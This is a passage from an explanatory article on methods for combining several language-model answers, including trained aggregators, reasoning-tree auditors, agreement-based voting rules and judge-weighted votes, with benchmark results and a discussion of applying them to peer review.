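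The tests are small, though, with 30 problems each. The 4.1-point lead over the vote on AIME25 is about one problem, and the gains on all four tests add up to about five problems out of 120. Zhao and colleagues averaged over many sets of attempts, which removes most of the luck in the models' answers but not the luck in which problems the competitions included.

AggLM also beat the majority vote on attempts from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model whose attempts were not in its training data. It scored 79.7% against the vote's 78.7% on AIME25, and 53.0% against 44.6% on HMMT24. It had apparently learned something general about comparing solutions, not just one model's typical mistakes.

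An aggregator can beat a majority vote either by choosing a correct attempt that was outnumbered or by writing a correct solution that none of the attempts contained. Zhao and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the task was to count the amounts up to 1,000 cents for which a simple change-making method uses the fewest possible coins. Only one of the eight attempts was correct. AggLM compared how the attempts had counted the amounts for which the method fails, and chose the correct answer, 610. In the second example, all eight attempts were wrong, and AggLM worked out the correct answer itself. The overall scores combine both kinds of success, so they can't be used to tell how often AggLM sided with a correct minority.

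AggLM's lead over the vote was largest when few attempts gave the most frequent answer, and it did about as well as the vote when many did. With eight attempts, the most frequent answer may come from only two or three, which is not a majority. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that AggLM chooses better among scattered answers, but weaker evidence that it can reject a wrong answer shared by five or six attempts.

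### How a model might learn to follow the majority

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of easy sets while keeping all the hard ones. The second column below shows how often a model would earn the reward by copying the most frequent answer. The last column shows the average score across the four tests. For comparison, the vote averaged 42.4% and the untrained aggregator 41.5%.

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Copying rewarded | AIME25 | Average of four tests |
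|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 5% | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 49.6 | 46.4 |
| 20 | 17% | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| 50 | 33% | 50.0 | 46.5 |
| 270 (all easy sets) | 73% | 46.7 | 43.0 |

When training included every easy set, the model did barely better than a majority vote. It had still seen all the hard sets, so the extra easy ones seem to have hurt its performance, plausibly by rewarding it for copying the majority. If the most frequent answer is right 73% of the time, a model can earn most of the available reward by counting answers, and it gains little by checking the solutions. Language models may learn to follow the majority in much the same way from any training data in which the most frequent answer is usually right.

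The scores don't prove this explanation, since a model can do badly without copying anyone. Another explanation may be that easy sets weaken the training signal. If all eight combined solutions to a problem are correct, none earns more than the average and the model learns nothing from them. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often each trained model followed wrong majorities.

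Training on hard sets alone worked badly too. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewards that were too rare to learn from. But adding five easy sets per hundred hard ones raised the average by four points, and that seems like too few easy sets to make rewards much more common. Perhaps a model that sees only hard sets learns to distrust the most frequent answer, and a few easy sets are enough to prevent that.

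### Checking where solutions diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes AgentAuditor, a system that finds where solutions diverge. It splits each solution into steps, merges steps with nearly the same meaning, and arranges the result as a tree. At each fork, an auditor model reads the steps that the solutions share and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

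In one example, the task is to work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the answer is three of each. One solution added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas, and another counted the host as a seventh eater. Either mistake is easy to miss in a fluent solution, but it stands out when the auditor compares the step with its counterpart on another branch.

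On school maths problems, a model that judged the complete solutions recovered only 6.7% of the correct answers that had been outvoted, compared with AgentAuditor's 65%, and it overturned about four times as many correct majorities. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the tree, because the auditor had also received special training. It was trained on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. The right branch had more supporters in some pairs and fewer in others, so the auditor couldn't learn to rely on the count. AggLM's mixture of easy and hard sets serves a similar purpose.

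The losses were larger on factual questions. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers when three agents answered questions from MuSiQue, each of which requires several facts, and from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| Judge of complete answers | 30.5 | 58.5 |
| Untrained auditor | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| Trained auditor | 34.2 | 63.4 |

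When the agents disagreed on a MuSiQue question, the trained auditor replaced the vote's answer half the time, and about a quarter of the replacements were correct. These rates and the change in accuracy imply that, for every 100 disputed questions, the auditor corrected 13 wrong answers and replaced nearly six correct answers with wrong ones. The vote had been right on only about 25 of the 100, so the auditor lost almost a quarter of the vote's correct answers. Accuracy still rose because the vote had made so many errors that the auditor could correct.

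Choosing differently among the agents' answers could not have fixed most of the remaining errors, because in 83% of the vote's mistakes on MuSiQue, none of the three agents had found the correct answer.

### Using the record of agreement

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use information about how often the models agree with one another on other questions. Their rule, *inverse surprising popularity*, compares the votes for each answer with an expected number of votes. The advantage of answer s is

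A(s) = n(s) − (e₁(s) + e₂(s) + … + e_N(s))

where n(s) is the number of votes for s and N is the number of models. To find eᵢ(s), we take each of the other models in turn, suppose that it had given a different answer from the one it gave, and look up how often model i gives answer s in such cases. The average of these probabilities is eᵢ(s). The answer with the largest advantage wins.

Ai and colleagues give an example with nine models and two possible answers. Four models are always right and the other five guess. On average, once in 32 questions, all five guess wrong and outvote the reliable models 5–4.

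- A reliable model always agrees with the other three reliable ones. If any of them had given the wrong answer, it would have done so too, which gives a probability of 0 for the right answer. The five guessers provide no information, so each gives a probability of one half. The average is (3 × 0 + 5 × 0.5) / 8, or 0.3125.
- A guesser has a probability of one half whatever the others say.
- The expected total is 4 × 0.3125 + 5 × 0.5, or 3.75 votes, which leaves 5.25 for the wrong answer.

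The right answer has four votes to the wrong answer's five, but it wins because its advantage is 0.25 and the wrong answer's is −0.25.

The rule needs no answer key, but it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose the four models that always agree are copies of one model that also guesses. Their record of agreement would be the same, and the rule would again choose their answer over the other five's. Ai and colleagues prove that the rule gives the right answer a larger average advantage than voting does. They assume that the models err independently, or that their errors are related only because some questions are harder than others. Models that share particular misconceptions, as those in Kohli's study seem to, would violate both assumptions.

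In practice the gains were small. With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.3% on UltraFeedback, where the models predict which of two responses is preferred, and from 89.3% to 90.0% on MMLU. It also rose from 85.2% to 85.8% in predicting which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

Ai and colleagues got slightly better results on the first two tasks by estimating each model's accuracy from the record of agreement and weighting its vote accordingly. The weights follow a logarithmic formula that matches Shapley and Grofman's when there are two options. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, this method reached 24.8%, compared with 18.7% for inverse surprising popularity and 17.2% for the vote. All these figures are net gains, so the methods may also have overturned some correct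 majorities. GPT-4o alone scored 91.0% on MMLU, better than any of the combinations.

### Letting a judge weight the votes

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested a combining rule on a much more recent model. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write solutions to 16,278 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects, and drew sets of eight. In a separate call, the same model ranked the eight explanations without seeing which answer each had selected. A solution's vote then counted for

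w = (8 − i)ᵗ

where i is its rank, starting from 0 for the best, and t sets the judge's influence. When t is 0, every vote counts as 1 and the rule is an ordinary vote. When t is 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Two solutions ranked first and second can then defeat six that agree on another answer, by 113 to 91. A single solution can't do so even if the judge ranks it first, because it would lose by 64 to 140.

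Ordinary voting was right 63.8% of the time. With t between 2 and 4, accuracy rose to 70.8–71.0%. Always taking the judge's first choice gave 69.0%, so the vote counts still contained useful information.

Ji and colleagues found that the judge's first choice beat the vote by 6 to 8 points on questions where some, but no more than 62.5%, of DeepSeek's solutions were correct. It did 3.2 points worse than the vote when more than 62.5%, but not all, were correct. The mixed rule probably avoids some of this loss, which would explain why it did better overall. The judge's lead over the vote also shrank as the number of solutions grew, from 13.5 points with two solutions to almost nothing with 14.

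The judge was least reliable on questions that DeepSeek rarely answered correctly, where correct explanations are usually in the minority. On these questions, it ranked correct explanations below wrong ones more often than not. This wasn't mainly because the correct explanations were outnumbered in the prompt. When Ji and colleagues always gave the judge exactly two correct and six wrong explanations, it still did worse on the questions that DeepSeek seldom got right. Hard questions seem to produce mistakes that are both common and difficult to recognize.

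Hiding the votes from the judge didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered medical questions, and a final judge read their responses and decided. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one copy had given the right one, the judge kept the common answer 73% of the time. In another version, the judge received only a pool of evidence, without names, vote counts or links between evidence and answers. It then chose the common wrong answer 60% of the time. Yet its overall accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 42.2% when it saw full responses and 41.1% for a simple vote. Since the judge followed fewer wrong majorities without becoming more accurate, it must have lost correct answers elsewhere.

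### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these tasks have answers that researchers can check. AggLM's reward and the auditor's training pairs depend on knowing the right answer. The voting rules can run without an answer key, but researchers still need one to test whether the rules help.

For peer review, the closest substitute is the conference's decision. In the ICLR reviews that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, the decision differed from the reviewers' majority on 14.8% of the papers. Easy cases, where the majority matched the decision, therefore outnumbered hard ones by nearly six to one, an even more lopsided mixture than the one that made AggLM barely better than a majority vote. A developer could discard most of the easy papers, but many of the remaining decisions would be partly arbitrary, since two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of the submissions they both reviewed. Chairs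 also overrule reviewers for reasons that don't appear in the reviews. A model trained on these cases might learn to guess when chairs overrule reviewers without learning to check whether a lone objection is sound.

Inverse surprising popularity would need a record of how the same assessors vote on many papers. Human reviewers usually review only a few papers at the same conference, so their record would be too short. Model reviewers could provide a long one, but the method would count their shared mistakes as evidence of reliability.

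A summary of public opinion has no correct minority to find, so rewarding a model for siding with the smaller group would make the summary less accurate. A developer could instead reward the model for matching the true share of people who hold each view, but someone would have to count them first.
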